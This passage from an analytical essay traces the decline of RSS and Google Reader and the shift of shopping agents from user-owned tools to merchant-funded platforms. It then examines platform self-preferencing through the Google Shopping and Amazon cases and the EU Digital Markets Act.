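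From early 2011 Google fixed only critical faults in Reader. Later that year it replaced Reader's sharing features with sharing through Google+. Shih stopped sharing almost completely and guessed that other people had too. Around the same time the engineer Mihai Parparita fixed some hard-to-see links and announced the fix on Reader's Twitter account, whose next tweet announced Reader's closure. Parparita recalls in *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023) that a marketing colleague told him afterwards to get any future tweets approved, because an executive didn't want users to think Google was still working on Reader.

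Google announced on 13 March 2013 that it would close Google Reader, the fifth item in a list of discontinued products. Hölzle (2013) wrote in *A second spring of cleaning* that Google was closing it because use had declined over the years and the company wanted to focus on fewer products, but he gave no user numbers. Reader closed on 1 July.

Marco Arment, who created the reading app Instapaper, believed that use had declined but doubted that this was the whole reason. In *Lockdown*, Arment (2013) argued that Google wanted people to read and share through Google+ so that it could compete with Facebook for advertising data. His theory fits Shih's account of a team that repeatedly lost people to social projects. But Arment was inferring Google's motive from outside the company, and Google could have wanted to catch up with Facebook for several reasons.

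Google Reader's users had plenty of replacements to choose from. *Google Reader is dead, long live RSS* (Muse, 2013) lists Feedly, AOL Reader and Digg Reader among them. Guay writes that three million people joined Feedly and 60,000 joined NewsBlur in the two weeks after Google announced Reader's closure, but he gives no source for either number. People could take their subscriptions with them, but the communities that had formed around shared articles were lost. Dave Winer, one of the creators of RSS, said he wouldn't miss Reader. He had never relied on a big company for all his news, because he didn't trust its interests to match his own closely enough.

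### Twitter, Apple and Firefox drop feeds

Twitter once offered an RSS feed of each user's tweets. In May 2011, *Twitter and Facebook Kill RSS*, by the web designer Jeffrey Zeldman, passed on a premature report that Twitter had removed RSS completely. EDINA, a data service at the University of Edinburgh, explained that Twitter had removed the link from users' pages but the feeds still worked for people who knew where to look. Twitter switched them off in June 2013, when it retired an old version of the interface that other companies' software used to fetch tweets.

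Twitter said it dropped RSS because few people still used it, The Drum's *API v1 for RSS, ATOM and XML on Twitter retires* (2013) reported. That was probably true, although hiding the link to the feeds likely contributed to the low use. The Next Web (2013) connected Twitter's tighter control of outside apps over the previous year with features important to its advertising. RSS subscribers could read tweets without visiting Twitter, so they were worth little to a company that sold advertisements there.

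Apple removed the RSS button from its Safari browser in July 2012 and took feeds out of Mail in the same round of updates. A columnist at The Mac Observer complained that his saved feeds had vanished without warning. Mozilla took more care when it removed feeds from Firefox on 11 December 2018. It turned each user's "live bookmarks", which showed a site's latest headlines in the bookmarks menu, into ordinary bookmarks and saved the feed addresses in an OPML file on the user's desktop.

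Mozilla removed live bookmarks and feed previews from Firefox because each appeared in only about 0.01 per cent of browsing sessions. *Firefox removes core product support for RSS/Atom feeds*, a post explaining the decision, also acknowledges that live bookmarks couldn't track whether someone had read an article and didn't work on phones. The low usage may have been partly due to these flaws, and the figures wouldn't have included people who used a separate feed reader.

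### Why most people never subscribed

Setting up RSS took effort, and many people never learned that it existed. In an August 2005 Yahoo survey of about 4,000 internet users, only 12 per cent had heard of RSS and 4 per cent had knowingly used it, according to the *Yahoo RSS awareness whitepaper* (2005), a blogger's summary of the results. Another 27 per cent had used it without knowing, on personalised start pages such as My Yahoo. This suggests that the set-up put people off more than the idea of following sites did.

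Three years later, Forrester, a market research company, reported in *What's Holding RSS Back?* (2008) that most people who hadn't adopted RSS still didn't understand how it was relevant to them. Google Reader's team also had trouble attracting casual users. Some disliked having to find sites to subscribe to, and others didn't want to read hundreds of articles a day, as Pierce (2023) wrote in The Verge's *How Google Reader died*.

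Unread items were a nuisance for enthusiasts. Muse described users declaring "RSS bankruptcy" by marking more than a thousand articles as read without looking at them. But most people in the Cornell study followed fewer than five feeds, and the average RSS user in Yahoo's survey followed 6.6. If each feed published ten items a day, five feeds would produce 50 items and 100 feeds would produce 1,000. Overload may explain why some heavy users gave up, but it can't explain why most people never started using feeds.

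The lack of ranking could be a problem even with very few feeds. Suppose a person follows a newspaper that publishes 50 stories a day and a friend who writes one blog post a week. In a list with the newest items first, the friend's post is one of 351 that week, and newer stories soon push it out of sight. The reader can put the friend in a separate folder, but then she is doing the sorting herself. Facebook sorted posts for its users, and in its own tests, people used the site less when it stopped sorting.

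RSS was also awkward for publishers who relied on advertising. If they put a whole article in the feed, subscribers had no need to visit the page with the advertisements. If they included only a summary, subscribers had to click through to read the rest. Audiences were also hard to measure, because a program that checks a feed every hour makes 168 requests a week whether or not anyone reads it.

The evidence that this drove publishers away is thin, however, and feeds could bring in many visitors. According to a 2005 news item reposted in a forum thread, *Interesting feature on RSS feeds*, the New York Times site got 7.3 million visits from its feeds in April that year, up from about 500,000 a month at the end of 2003. In March 2013, Fortune's *Cry the beloved Google Reader* claimed that Reader still sent websites more traffic than Google+ did.

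Social networks probably did more damage, because they offered articles and an audience together. A blog post sent by RSS reached people who had already subscribed, but one shared on Facebook or Twitter could also reach their friends. Parparita noticed that after Twitter became fashionable in 2007, some prominent users began saying they no longer needed RSS. This baffled him because Twitter limited posts to 140 characters and didn't keep track of what people had read. In retrospect he saw Twitter as a simpler product taking users from a more capable one. People who had never wanted to keep track of everything didn't need a record of what they had read.

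### Did closing Reader cause the decline?

RSS was losing readers before Google announced that it would close Google Reader. The share of online American adults who used RSS weekly fell from about 7 per cent in 2008 to just over 4 per cent in 2012, according to Forrester's *The Data Digest*. Apple had dropped feeds by then, and Twitter had hidden them.

Google's earlier actions may still have contributed to the decline. *Google Reader killed RSS*, an essay by a developer who had worked on a rival, argues that Reader's existence made it hard to run a competing service. Fetching thousands of feeds was expensive, but nobody could charge for a service that Google gave away, and investors assumed Google would win. Google then neglected Reader for years while social networks improved. The developer had an obvious reason to resent Reader, and his own service had only about a thousand users, but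 his argument is plausible. It would explain why use was already falling when Google cited the fall as a reason to close Reader.

Forrester's figures don't show how much of the fall came after Google stopped developing Reader in 2011, so they can't settle whether Google caused most of it. But no feed reader has become widely popular since Google closed Reader in 2013, even though rivals no longer had to compete with a free Google product and people could move their subscriptions in minutes. This is a reason to doubt that Google was mostly to blame. A better Reader might have kept more of its users, but Google would still have had to persuade everyone else to choose their own sources.

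### Podcasts and newsletters

A podcast is an RSS feed with audio attached. Each item contains an "enclosure", which gives the address, size and type of a media file. The listener's app downloads or streams the file when a new episode appears. Only 2 per cent of internet users listened to podcasts in 2005, according to the same Yahoo survey, as reported in Search Engine Watch's *Study*. But by 2018 Mozilla's planning note, *Removing feed support from Firefox*, described podcasts as more successful than text feeds.

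Podcasts probably avoided several of the problems that held back text feeds. Like My Yahoo's users, podcast listeners don't need to know that RSS exists. They can find a show by name in an app and press a button to follow it. An episode may last an hour, so most people can follow only a few shows and need ranking less. A presenter can also read out an advertisement during the episode, so it reaches listeners whichever app they use.

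Newsletters were even easier to adopt, because nearly everyone already had an email account and could subscribe by typing in an address. Writers could also keep their subscriber list if they changed newsletter services. Guay, writing for Buttondown, which sells newsletter software, argues that feeds and email endured because they connect readers directly to writers, with no algorithm in between. He overstates the case for email, since email providers filter spam. Email also gives readers less control than RSS, which lets them unsubscribe by deleting a feed from their own list. Newsletter subscribers have to give the sender their address and rely on the sender to stop using it when they want to leave.

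RSS is still in use. The UK's National Archives, in *OPML File*, describes OPML as still commonly used for backing up and sharing lists of feeds. It is much harder to say how many people use those lists. Guay's July 2026 essay gives no current figures for RSS or newsletters, and Mozilla's figures are from 2018 and cover only two features of one browser. No company sees all the requests that feed readers make, so a reliable count would need a new survey like Forrester's. The number of podcast listeners wouldn't show how many people choose their own feeds either, because many now listen on Spotify or YouTube, which also recommend what to play next.

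## Why did platforms outcompete user-owned profiles and agents?

Feed readers had a small audience, but they left the choosing to their users. Shopping agents, or shopbots, are a better test of what would have happened to software that chose on its user's behalf. They collected prices for a product from many online shops and listed them. In 1997 one shopbot, Jango, ran in the user's own browser. By early 2001 most shopbots were websites that sold merchants a higher place in their lists.

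Five things could explain this and the wider success of platforms: platforms pooled their users' data, saved people effort, could refuse outside software, earned money from merchants and already had an audience. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but shopbots, which needed no pooled data, help to distinguish between them.

### Pooling data without owning it

Collaborative filtering can recommend unfamiliar films to a person only if other people have rated some of the same films as she has. Suppose a site offers 10,000 films and each member has rated 50, chosen at random. Two members would have 50 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.25, films in common on average, and 78 per cent of pairs would have none. A recommender that compares two people only if they share at least five films could use about one pair in 220,000. For any one member, it would probably find no matches in a club of 1,000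 people and about 45 on a site with 10 million. Real ratings cluster on popular films, so overlaps are more common than this.

The benefit of a larger pool shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose a system predicts a user's rating by averaging the ratings of n like-minded people, whose opinions scatter around the user's by one star. The chance error in the average is 1/√n, which is 0.32 stars with 10 people, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. GroupLens's 250 volunteers were enough for useful predictions. Obscure items need far larger pools. If one member in 100,000 has seen a film, a site needs 10 million members to collect 100 opinions of it. A very large platform therefore has an advantage over a medium-sized rival, but mostly for items that few people know.

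Pooling also doesn't require one company to hold everybody's profile. In federated learning, a method that Google researchers developed in the mid-2010s, a server sends the same model to many phones. Each phone adjusts the model using its owner's data and returns only the adjusted numbers. The server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more examples:

new value = Σ over phones of (examples on this phone / examples on all phones) × this phone's value

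Suppose the model is one number, which starts at 0.3. A phone with 30 examples adjusts it to 0.5, and a phone with 10 examples adjusts it to 0.1. The new value is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.4. The server never receives the 40 examples.

Google has used this method to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Google still decides what the model learns to predict, and the returned numbers can reveal something about the owner's data unless engineers add further protection. The example shows that somebody has to coordinate the pool, but that the coordinator doesn't have to own the data in it. It doesn't show that the agents of the 1990s could have pooled data this way, because the method arrived about 20 years after Maes's mail clerk.

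### The effort of using an agent

Like GroupLens, the film recommender LikeMinds needed ratings before it could help, and it had people rate at least 12 films first (Windows Magazine, 1997). An online shop could learn from a customer's purchases instead. A customer who then moved to a new agent would have to start again unless she could take her profile with her.

A shopping agent needed no such training and could save a lot of time. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes a test in which seven people looked for the best prices for four pieces of software. The three who used the paper's agent, ShopBot, took about 13 minutes on average. Two people with only the browser's search tools took 58 minutes, and two who also had the addresses of twelve shops took 112 minutes, perhaps because checking each shop was tedious. The difference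 is large enough to take seriously, although the sample was tiny and Etzioni and Weld had founded Netbot, the company that made Jango, in 1996.

Few shoppers used shopbots. *No Comparison* (White, 2000), a Wall Street Journal report, quoted analysts who thought shopbots were easy to use but too unfamiliar. Waiting for results and reading through them were also a burden. *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets* (Smith, 2002) reviewed a study of one shopbot in which the most common wait for prices was 45 seconds and a tenth of searches reached the three-minute limit. Under the study's assumptions about the burden of waiting and comparing, 90 per cent of customers facing a list of 28 shops would have done better to go straight to their favourite.

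Speed and reliability gave companies a technical reason to move shopbots onto their own servers. An agent in the user's browser had to query every shop for its price while the user waited, and live queries returned more errors than a database did. DealTime, one of the two most visited shopbots in 2000, kept prices in a database, and its chief executive told White that everyone now accepted this was how to do it. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but many competitors had adopted the method at least in part.

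### The shops that blocked BargainFinder

Andersen Consulting built the first shopbot, BargainFinder, in 1995. A user entered the title and artist of a music CD, and BargainFinder asked nine online shops for the price. All the requests came from one central site, so a shop could recognise and block them. Guttman, Moukas and Maes report in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* that a third of the shops did. When Doorenbos and colleagues tried BargainFinder, three of the eight shops it contacted blocked it and three gave prices. It failed at the other two, possibly because its hand-written instructions for those sites were out of date.

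Smith writes that most of the shops quickly blocked BargainFinder. The higher figure may include shops that left early, since by another account the list began with fourteen shops and several dropped out immediately. Either way, as many little-known merchants asked to be added as there were shops that blocked it, so the shops were not united.

The shops that refused BargainFinder did not want to compete on price alone, and it bypassed the extra services on their sites. They had some reason to worry about shopbots. Waldfogel and Chen's *Does Information Undermine Brand?* (2003) followed more than 30,000 households in 1998 and 1999 and found that people who started using price-comparison sites cut their shopping at well-known retailers by about a tenth.

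*The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* (Crowston and MacInnes, 2001) modelled the decision for two shops selling the same product. Each cell below shows illustrative changes in profit, first for the low-price shop and then for the high-price shop.

| | High-price shop accepts agent | High-price shop blocks agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-price shop accepts agent | +2, −3 | +1, −2 |
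| Low-price shop blocks agent | −1, +2 | 0, 0 |

The low-price shop does better by accepting the agent, whatever its rival does. The high-price shop can therefore expect an agent to exist, and it blocks the agent because losing 2 is better than losing 3. Shops whose products differ in more than price have less to fear from agents, so the model predicts they will let agents in.

Crowston and MacInnes checked these predictions against shopping sites in 1996 and 2000. As predicted, insurers and hotels accepted comparison services, while CD shops resisted them. But computer and book sellers cooperated, even though different shops sell identical books. One service, BestBookBuys, compared 23 sellers, including Amazon and Barnes & Noble, and earned referral fees from them. Merchants that could have blocked an agent were often willing to pay it for customers.

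Jango fits the access explanation even less well. Its first version worked "in concert with a user's web browser" (University of Washington, *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping*, 1997). Its requests came from each user's own browser, so they looked to shops like visits from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues thought this left merchants with few options, because any shop with a public catalogue had to let Jango read it.

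The web portal Excite bought Netbot in October 1997. By December it had converted Netbot's shopping agent, Jango, into a program on its own site, as Tweney (1997) reported in *Shopping agents help consumers find the best deals*. Excite also kept the list of shops that Jango searched. Blocking by merchants cannot explain the move to Excite's site, because an agent in the user's browser could avoid blocking more easily. Excite wanted the merchants as partners, and its co-founder Joe Kraus told Tweney that the shopping service would give them somewhere to display their goods.

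### Permission from the site or from the user

Two American lawsuits later gave websites a stronger way to keep outsiders away. One involved Bidder's Edge, which let people search more than 100 auction sites at once. By March 2000 about 69 per cent of the items in its database came from eBay, and it expected to lose a third of its users without them. eBay had allowed it to collect listings for a while, but the two companies couldn't agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a user ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually, which made searches faster and let it alert users when an auction changed. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge got around the block by sending its requests through other computers.

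In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, Judge Whyte (2000) temporarily barred Bidder's Edge from using automated programs on eBay's site without written permission. He relied on the danger that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and together slow down or crash eBay's system. Bidder's Edge alone was making about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53 per cent of the total even by eBay's estimate. eBay compared them to an army of robots checking prices in a competitor's shop, but Whyte thought the comparison inappropriate because the robots would be invisible and make up fewer than two in every hundred customers.

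That reasoning applies more naturally to companies that copy a whole site than to a program that looks up one item for its owner. Bidder's Edge co-founder Kimbo Mundy had seen this difference in 1997, when he and a correspondent discussed by email whether customers who used a tool to check a site were in a safer legal position than a business that checked it repeatedly and distributed the results for profit.

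Users' own permission was at issue in Facebook's case against Power Ventures, whose site let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power logged into users' accounts with login details they had provided, according to *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence*, on Eric Goldman's blog. In December 2008, it began a promotion offering $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. If users agreed, Power created events, photos or status updates on their Facebook profiles. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to another.

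A federal appeals court found that Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, but only by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its letter. Breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016). According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, users' consent had made Power's earlier access lawful, but the letter overrode that consent. Power owed almost $80,000 in damages and could not use Facebook for commercial purposes without Facebook's permission. The appeals court upheld this in January 2019, according to an update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016).

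Power is an imperfect example of a user's agent, because it ran a central service and its promotion sent more than 60,000 emails through Facebook's system. Even so, the ruling means that a user's consent may not be enough once a site has objected, and the issue has returned in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. The lawsuits can explain only part of the platforms' success, because Facebook already had more than 130 million users at the time of the promotion, and most shopbots had reached agreements with merchants long before the ruling.

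### Shopbots on the merchants' payroll

Before it had released anything, Netbot planned to earn its money from merchants. In March 1997 it was offering Jango as a free download and hoped to sell sponsorship of product categories to manufacturers and advertising space to retailers (Baker, 1997, *Netbot shops the Internet's myriad malls*). Jango was therefore never purely its user's agent. It was installed on the user's own computer, but Netbot expected payment from the shops that Jango searched.

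In January 1999 most shopbots were free. The exception in the Los Angeles Times' *Search Bots Can Ease Very Real Frustrations of Online Shoppers* was AltaMax, which cost $19.95. Because so few companies charged users, we can't tell whether people would have paid.

At first, stand-alone shopbots typically sorted shops by price and earned money from banner advertisements and commissions of 3 to 5 per cent on sales. Even the commissions gave them a slight reason to prefer expensive shops, since a 4 per cent commission is $8 on a $200 camera and $9.20 on a $230 one. In late 2000 and early 2001, most of them began letting merchants pay for priority placement. Placement fees then supplied about 40 per cent of a typical shopbot's revenue, banners about 50 per cent and commissions about 10 per cent.

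Smith describes shopbots as having "divided loyalties" because they needed both shoppers and merchants, and a list that always sent everyone to the cheapest shop would drive other merchants away. In an economic model he reviews, a shopbot makes the most money when some merchants stay out and prices still differ. If every merchant joined and prices fell to the same level, shoppers would have no reason to compare them.

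Shoppers didn't necessarily want results sorted by price alone. In nearly 40,000 searches for books on the shopbot DealTime in late 1999, only 49 per cent of customers chose the cheapest offer. Customers would pay about $1.72 more to buy from Amazon than from a little-known shop, partly because they seemed to trust it to deliver on time. A shopbot could reasonably have ranked reliable shops higher, but a placement fee is poor evidence of reliability because it shows how much a shop will pay for attention.

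A shopbot could take merchants' money without selling its rankings. PriceScan charged for direct links to product pages but refused to sell higher positions, and it advertised the refusal. In July 2000 it had just over 450,000 visitors, twice as many as a year earlier. DealTime and mySimon, which both sold higher positions, had 3.1 million and 1.9 million. Each had spent about $10 million on a holiday advertising campaign, so their larger audiences don't show that shoppers preferred paid rankings. The campaigns suggest how an honest service could lose, since shoppers had to hear of a shopbot before they could use it, and selling positions was one way to help pay for publicity.

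### The infomediary

In the late 1990s, John Hagel and Marc Singer, consultants at McKinsey, proposed another arrangement, in which a broker called an infomediary would hold its clients' profiles, hide their identities from merchants and bargain for them. Merchants would pay to reach clients who were likely to buy, and the clients would receive money or better offers. Hagel and Singer meant the broker to act for its clients, even though much of its income would come from merchants.

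No infomediary of this kind became a mass service. Maes's company Firefly came fairly close with its profiling standard, but Microsoft bought it in 1998 (Taylor, *Bot Till You Drop*, 1999).

A broker would have had trouble getting started. Merchants had little reason to negotiate with a broker that had few clients, and clients had little reason to hand over their profiles until merchants made good offers. Merchants could also record what people did on their own sites without paying anyone. The rewards may also have been too small. If merchants paid $20 a year to reach one client and the broker kept half, the client would receive about 83 cents a month. These reasons are plausible but conjectural, because no case lets us test one apart from the others.

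### Putting the agent where people already were

Portals, the sites where many people started on the Web, could offer a shopbot to an audience they already had. Excite put a link to Jango directly under its main search box, according to *Excite Integrates Classifieds With Auctions*. AOL used DealTime's technology in its shopping section and showed DealTime's name and a link on the results pages. A user-owned agent had no such placement. Portals could also sell advertising around the results, which was one of the attractions when go2net, another web company, opened a comparison site (*go2net Launches Comparison Shopping Web Site*).

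A company that bought an agent could also change what it searched. Amazon bought the shopbot Junglee for $180 million in 1998. By March 1999, visitors could no longer use it to compare prices for books or music, two of Amazon's main products. Amazon's spokesman denied that this limited their choice, saying that Amazon had absorbed Junglee's technology into a service that helped them find what they wanted. But Taylor pointed out that a shopper looking for a Tom Clancy novel would not learn what Barnes & Noble charged for it.

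Owning a large audience didn't guarantee that a product would succeed. By July 2000, Excite's Jango had fewer than 200,000 visitors a month, too few for the company that measured web traffic to report, though that figure may not include everyone who reached it through Excite's pages. Google had a far larger audience, but Google Reader also failed to become a mass product. The purchases show that portals and shops thought shopbots were worth owning. It is harder to show that bundling beat independent agents, because the two shopbots that pulled ahead in 2000 used portal deals and advertising campaigns at the same time.

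### Why ad blockers survived

Ad blockers face several of the same obstacles as a shopping agent, yet millions of people use them. A typical ad blocker is a browser extension that compares each part of a page with a shared list of known advertisements and hides or blocks whatever matches. Volunteers maintain many of these lists, so users benefit from pooled work without giving anyone a profile. After installation, an ad blocker needs almost no attention. It works on pages the user is already visiting, so sites that turn it away, as some do, also lose the user's visit.

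Jango's first version had the same advantage over the shops, and it didn't need profiles either. An important difference is that Jango cost more to run. Volunteers can keep a list of advertisements up to date, but Jango had to read the changing catalogues of many shops, and its investors expected a return. Ad blockers that become businesses also need to make money. The company behind Adblock Plus lets some advertisements through by default if they meet its standards, and it charges large advertisers for this. This makes payment the best-supported explanation of why shopbots began to favour merchants.

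Some early spam filters ran on the user's own computer and learned from the messages she marked as junk. Email providers now do most of the filtering, because they can learn from reports by millions of people and can stop a message before anyone downloads it. Pooling, convenience and bundling all favoured the provider, and most users have been glad of the result. A provider usually wants to stop spam as much as its users do, since spam costs money to handle and drives people away.

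Pooling and effort are therefore good reasons to run a filter centrally, but neither requires the filter to work against its user. Access mattered to BargainFinder and Power Ventures, but it doesn't explain why Jango moved to a server or why some merchants welcomed shopbots. We can't settle how much payment mattered, because nobody offered a good shopping agent that was paid for by its users and advertised as heavily as DealTime.

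## What happens when a platform ranks its own products?

After buying the shopbot Junglee, Amazon stopped it from comparing book prices. A platform can also leave rivals in the results but rank its own products or services above theirs. Economists and regulators call this self-preferencing if the platform does it for reasons other than merit. But a platform's product may come first because people like it best, and most of the disputes are about how to tell which reason explains a ranking.

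### When favouring its own product pays

Suppose an online marketplace earns a $3 commission when another company sells a kettle on its site, and $6 when it sells a kettle of its own brand. It has room for one kettle at the top of the page. If it puts the other company's kettle there, 10 of every 100 shoppers buy it and the marketplace earns $30. If it puts its own kettle there, only 7 buy it because it isn't as good, but the marketplace earns $42.

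The marketplace could still lose by promoting its own kettle, because some shoppers may notice that the results have got worse and go elsewhere. For every 100 shoppers:

change in profit = (own margin × own sales) − (commission × rival's sales) − (customers lost × future profit from each)

The first two terms give a gain of $12. If each customer is worth $20 in future profit, the promotion pays only if fewer than 0.6 of every 100 shoppers leave, or about one in 167. The risk of losing customers is a strong restraint on a shop with many competitors, but a weak one on a platform that people can't easily replace. A short A/B test would also overstate the promotion's benefit, since the extra $12 arrives at once and customers may take months to leave.

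A search engine has a stronger incentive to favor its own services, because it earns nothing when someone clicks on an unpaid link to a rival's. The commission in the formula is zero for those clicks, so showing its own service brings in more money even if few people want it.

Users don't always lose from this kind of bias. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) distinguish markets where sellers and consumers gain from the same things (congruence) from markets where one side gains at the other's expense (conflict).

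A simple example of congruence is a search engine that sends 1,000 people a day to two free map services, which earn money when people use them. An improvement would cost a service $600 a day and bring in an extra $1 from each of its users. If the search engine divides people equally, each service would earn only $500 more from the improvement, so neither makes it. If the search engine sends 800 people to one service, that service would earn $800 more, so it makes the improvement. Those 800 people get a better map than they would with an equal split, and the other 200 are no worse off.

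The interests of shops and buyers conflict most clearly over price. When two shops sell the same camera, every dollar one of them adds to its price is a dollar more for its buyers to pay. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, a shop charges more when it knows the search engine will send it most of the customers. Most other theoretical work also finds that self-preferencing harms consumers, though economists disagree about whether the platform profits from it.

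### Google Shopping

Google ran a comparison shopping service, similar to a shopbot, and displayed its results with pictures at or near the top of its search pages. Google's algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down, often past the first page, but Google did not apply them to its own service. The European Commission found that visits to rivals fell sharply after some of these demotions, while visits to Google's service grew.

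The Commission opened a competition case against Google in 2010 and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for abusing its dominance in search. It told Google to follow a "principle of equal treatment", according to Kirkwood's *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026). Google replied that it had been improving its results, because shoppers prefer links straight to a product, and that the Commission had underestimated competition from Amazon.

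Google's first point has some merit, since a comparison site adds a step between the search and the purchase. But if Google demoted comparison sites because shoppers found them unhelpful, it should have applied the same standard to its own.

The EU's General Court upheld the decision and the fine in November 2021, as The Verge reported in *Google loses key appeal against €2.4 billion EU shopping antitrust case* (2021). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, later rejected Google's final appeal. It confirmed that self-preferencing can be an abuse in itself if it restricts competition on the merits, meaning competition by offering something better or cheaper. The ruling doesn't ban all self-preferencing by dominant companies, so a regulator still has to show what was wrong with the way a company promoted its own product.

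To comply with the 2017 decision, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the box of product advertisements on its search pages. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, an account of a later Commission decision, describes how the box works. A shop gives its product list to a comparison service and pays the service to bid on its behalf. Google's own comparison service bids in the same auctions. Nearly all the advertisements lead to shops rather than comparison sites. Rivals therefore gained some business as bidding agents for shops, but few visitors to their own sites.

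The auction also costs Google less than it costs rivals. Suppose a shop pays its comparison service 50 cents for each click, and competition pushes the winning bid up to 45 cents. A rival that wins pays Google 45 cents and keeps 5. If Google's own service wins, it pays the 45 cents to another part of Google, so the company keeps all 50.

A court in Stockholm has since ruled for Klarna Technologies in a damages claim over harm to comparison shopping. PPC Land puts the cost to Google at £950 million and reports that the court found the abuse had never stopped. This strongly supports the view that the remedy failed, though one company's claim can't show how every rival fared.

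### Measuring how Amazon ranks its own brands

Amazon sells batteries, cables and many other goods under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) studied how Amazon ranks them. They recruited a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded what each person searched for, which products appeared and where.

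Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data. Their advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as that of sponsored products. If sponsorship moved a product up ten places, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six places.

Waldfogel (2024) found a larger gap in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, using more than 8 million results from 100 common searches on 22 Amazon sites worldwide. After he accounted for a few basic product characteristics, Amazon's own products ranked 24 positions better on average, enough to move a product from 30th place to 6th. This advantage was large compared with those he calculated for 142 other popular brands, which makes it harder to argue that Amazon's products ranked well only because shoppers search for and trust familiar brands.

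Both studies compare products that match on the features researchers can see, such as price and customer ratings, a limitation Waldfogel acknowledges. Two packs of batteries may have the same price and rating, but Amazon may know that customers return its own pack less often. A ranking that took returns into account would put Amazon's pack higher without favouritism, but would look the same as self-preferencing in the data.

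The timing in Waldfogel's data is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. Amazon's 30-position advantage shrank shortly after September 2023, when the EU designated Amazon as a company subject to its new ban on self-preferencing. Amazon's products presumably did not suddenly get worse, so the change suggests that Amazon could adjust their ranking and did so under pressure, although it may have ranked some of them lower than they deserved.

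But another group of researchers found almost no evidence of self-preferencing in two tests on three of Amazon's national sites. They measured how visible each product was across an entire marketplace, instead of its position in particular searches. Their result could be consistent with the other findings if Amazon's brands rank very highly in some common searches but rarely appear in others.

Another approach is to compare sales at the same position. Suppose Amazon's batteries and a rival's each spend some time in fourth place, and 1,000 people see each of them there. If Amazon's sell 60 packs and the rival's sell 90, Amazon has probably been ranking its own batteries higher than their sales justify. If Amazon's sell at least as many, their high position may just reflect demand. This way, the researchers don't need to observe everything that makes a product attractive, because purchases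 already reflect it. But the test measures merit by sales, so it could find no bias in a ranking that promoted overpriced goods, as long as people bought them.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) compared two ways of testing rankings for bias, using simulations and data from sites including Amazon and Expedia. They began by defining bias in terms of surplus. Consumers' surplus is how much more they value their purchases than the price they pay, and sellers' surplus is what sellers gain from the sales. Some rankings are better for consumers and others for sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel call a ranking biased if a different order could increase one side's surplus without reducing the other's.

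Regulators can measure this, but it is a narrow idea of bias. A ranking that strongly favoured sellers would pass if every change that helped shoppers also made sellers worse off. The ranking in the kettle example would fail only if the better kettle's extra value to shoppers and its maker could outweigh the marketplace's loss.

### The cases against Amazon

Several sellers, sometimes including Amazon itself, may offer the same product on one Amazon page. Amazon chooses one seller's offer for the main purchase button, in a space called the Buy Box or "featured offer". Many people buy from that seller without looking at the others, so this choice can matter as much as the order of the search results.

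The European Commission investigated how Amazon chose the featured offer and whether it used private data about independent sellers to compete with them. Amazon settled the case by promising to stop using that data in its own retail business and to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer. It also agreed to show a second offer if that offer differed enough from the first on price or delivery.

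Italy's competition authority fined Amazon for reserving benefits such as the Prime label, which helps products sell, for sellers who paid for its warehousing and delivery service. The products belonged to other companies, but Amazon was still promoting its own service. Amazon could fairly say that shoppers, like DealTime's customers, value reliable delivery, but a seller who delivered just as reliably through another company would not have earned the label on the same terms.

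In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it biases search results towards its own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality" (quoted in Waldfogel). Internal records could settle this more convincingly than any outside comparison, because Amazon can see returns and complaints that researchers can't. Amazon says the practices the FTC is challenging have given shoppers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery.

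The lawsuit is mainly about prices. The FTC accuses Amazon of creating an artificial price floor across online retail. It also says Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products whose prices other shops would raise if Amazon did, and made more than $1 billion from it. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Amazon said the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low and is no longer in use.

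The California case connects ranking to prices more directly. The state claims that Amazon used the featured offer to discourage sellers from charging less on other sites. If that is true, a shopper could pay more even when Amazon features the cheapest offer on its own site. In April 2026 a state court refused to decide the case in Amazon's favour before trial, because too many facts about the policy were in dispute.

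In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge in the federal case to drop the claims about Project Nessie and its delivery business (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The judge had just refused to delay the trial, which was due to start in late March 2027, according to *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* (Koenig, 2026). In December, economists for the two sides disagreed in court about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies. A judge will decide the case without a jury, and the FTC has yet to prove its allegations.

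### The European ban on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, sets rules for companies it calls gatekeepers, whose platforms are important routes for businesses to reach customers. Article 6(5) bars gatekeepers from treating their own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar services from other companies. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.

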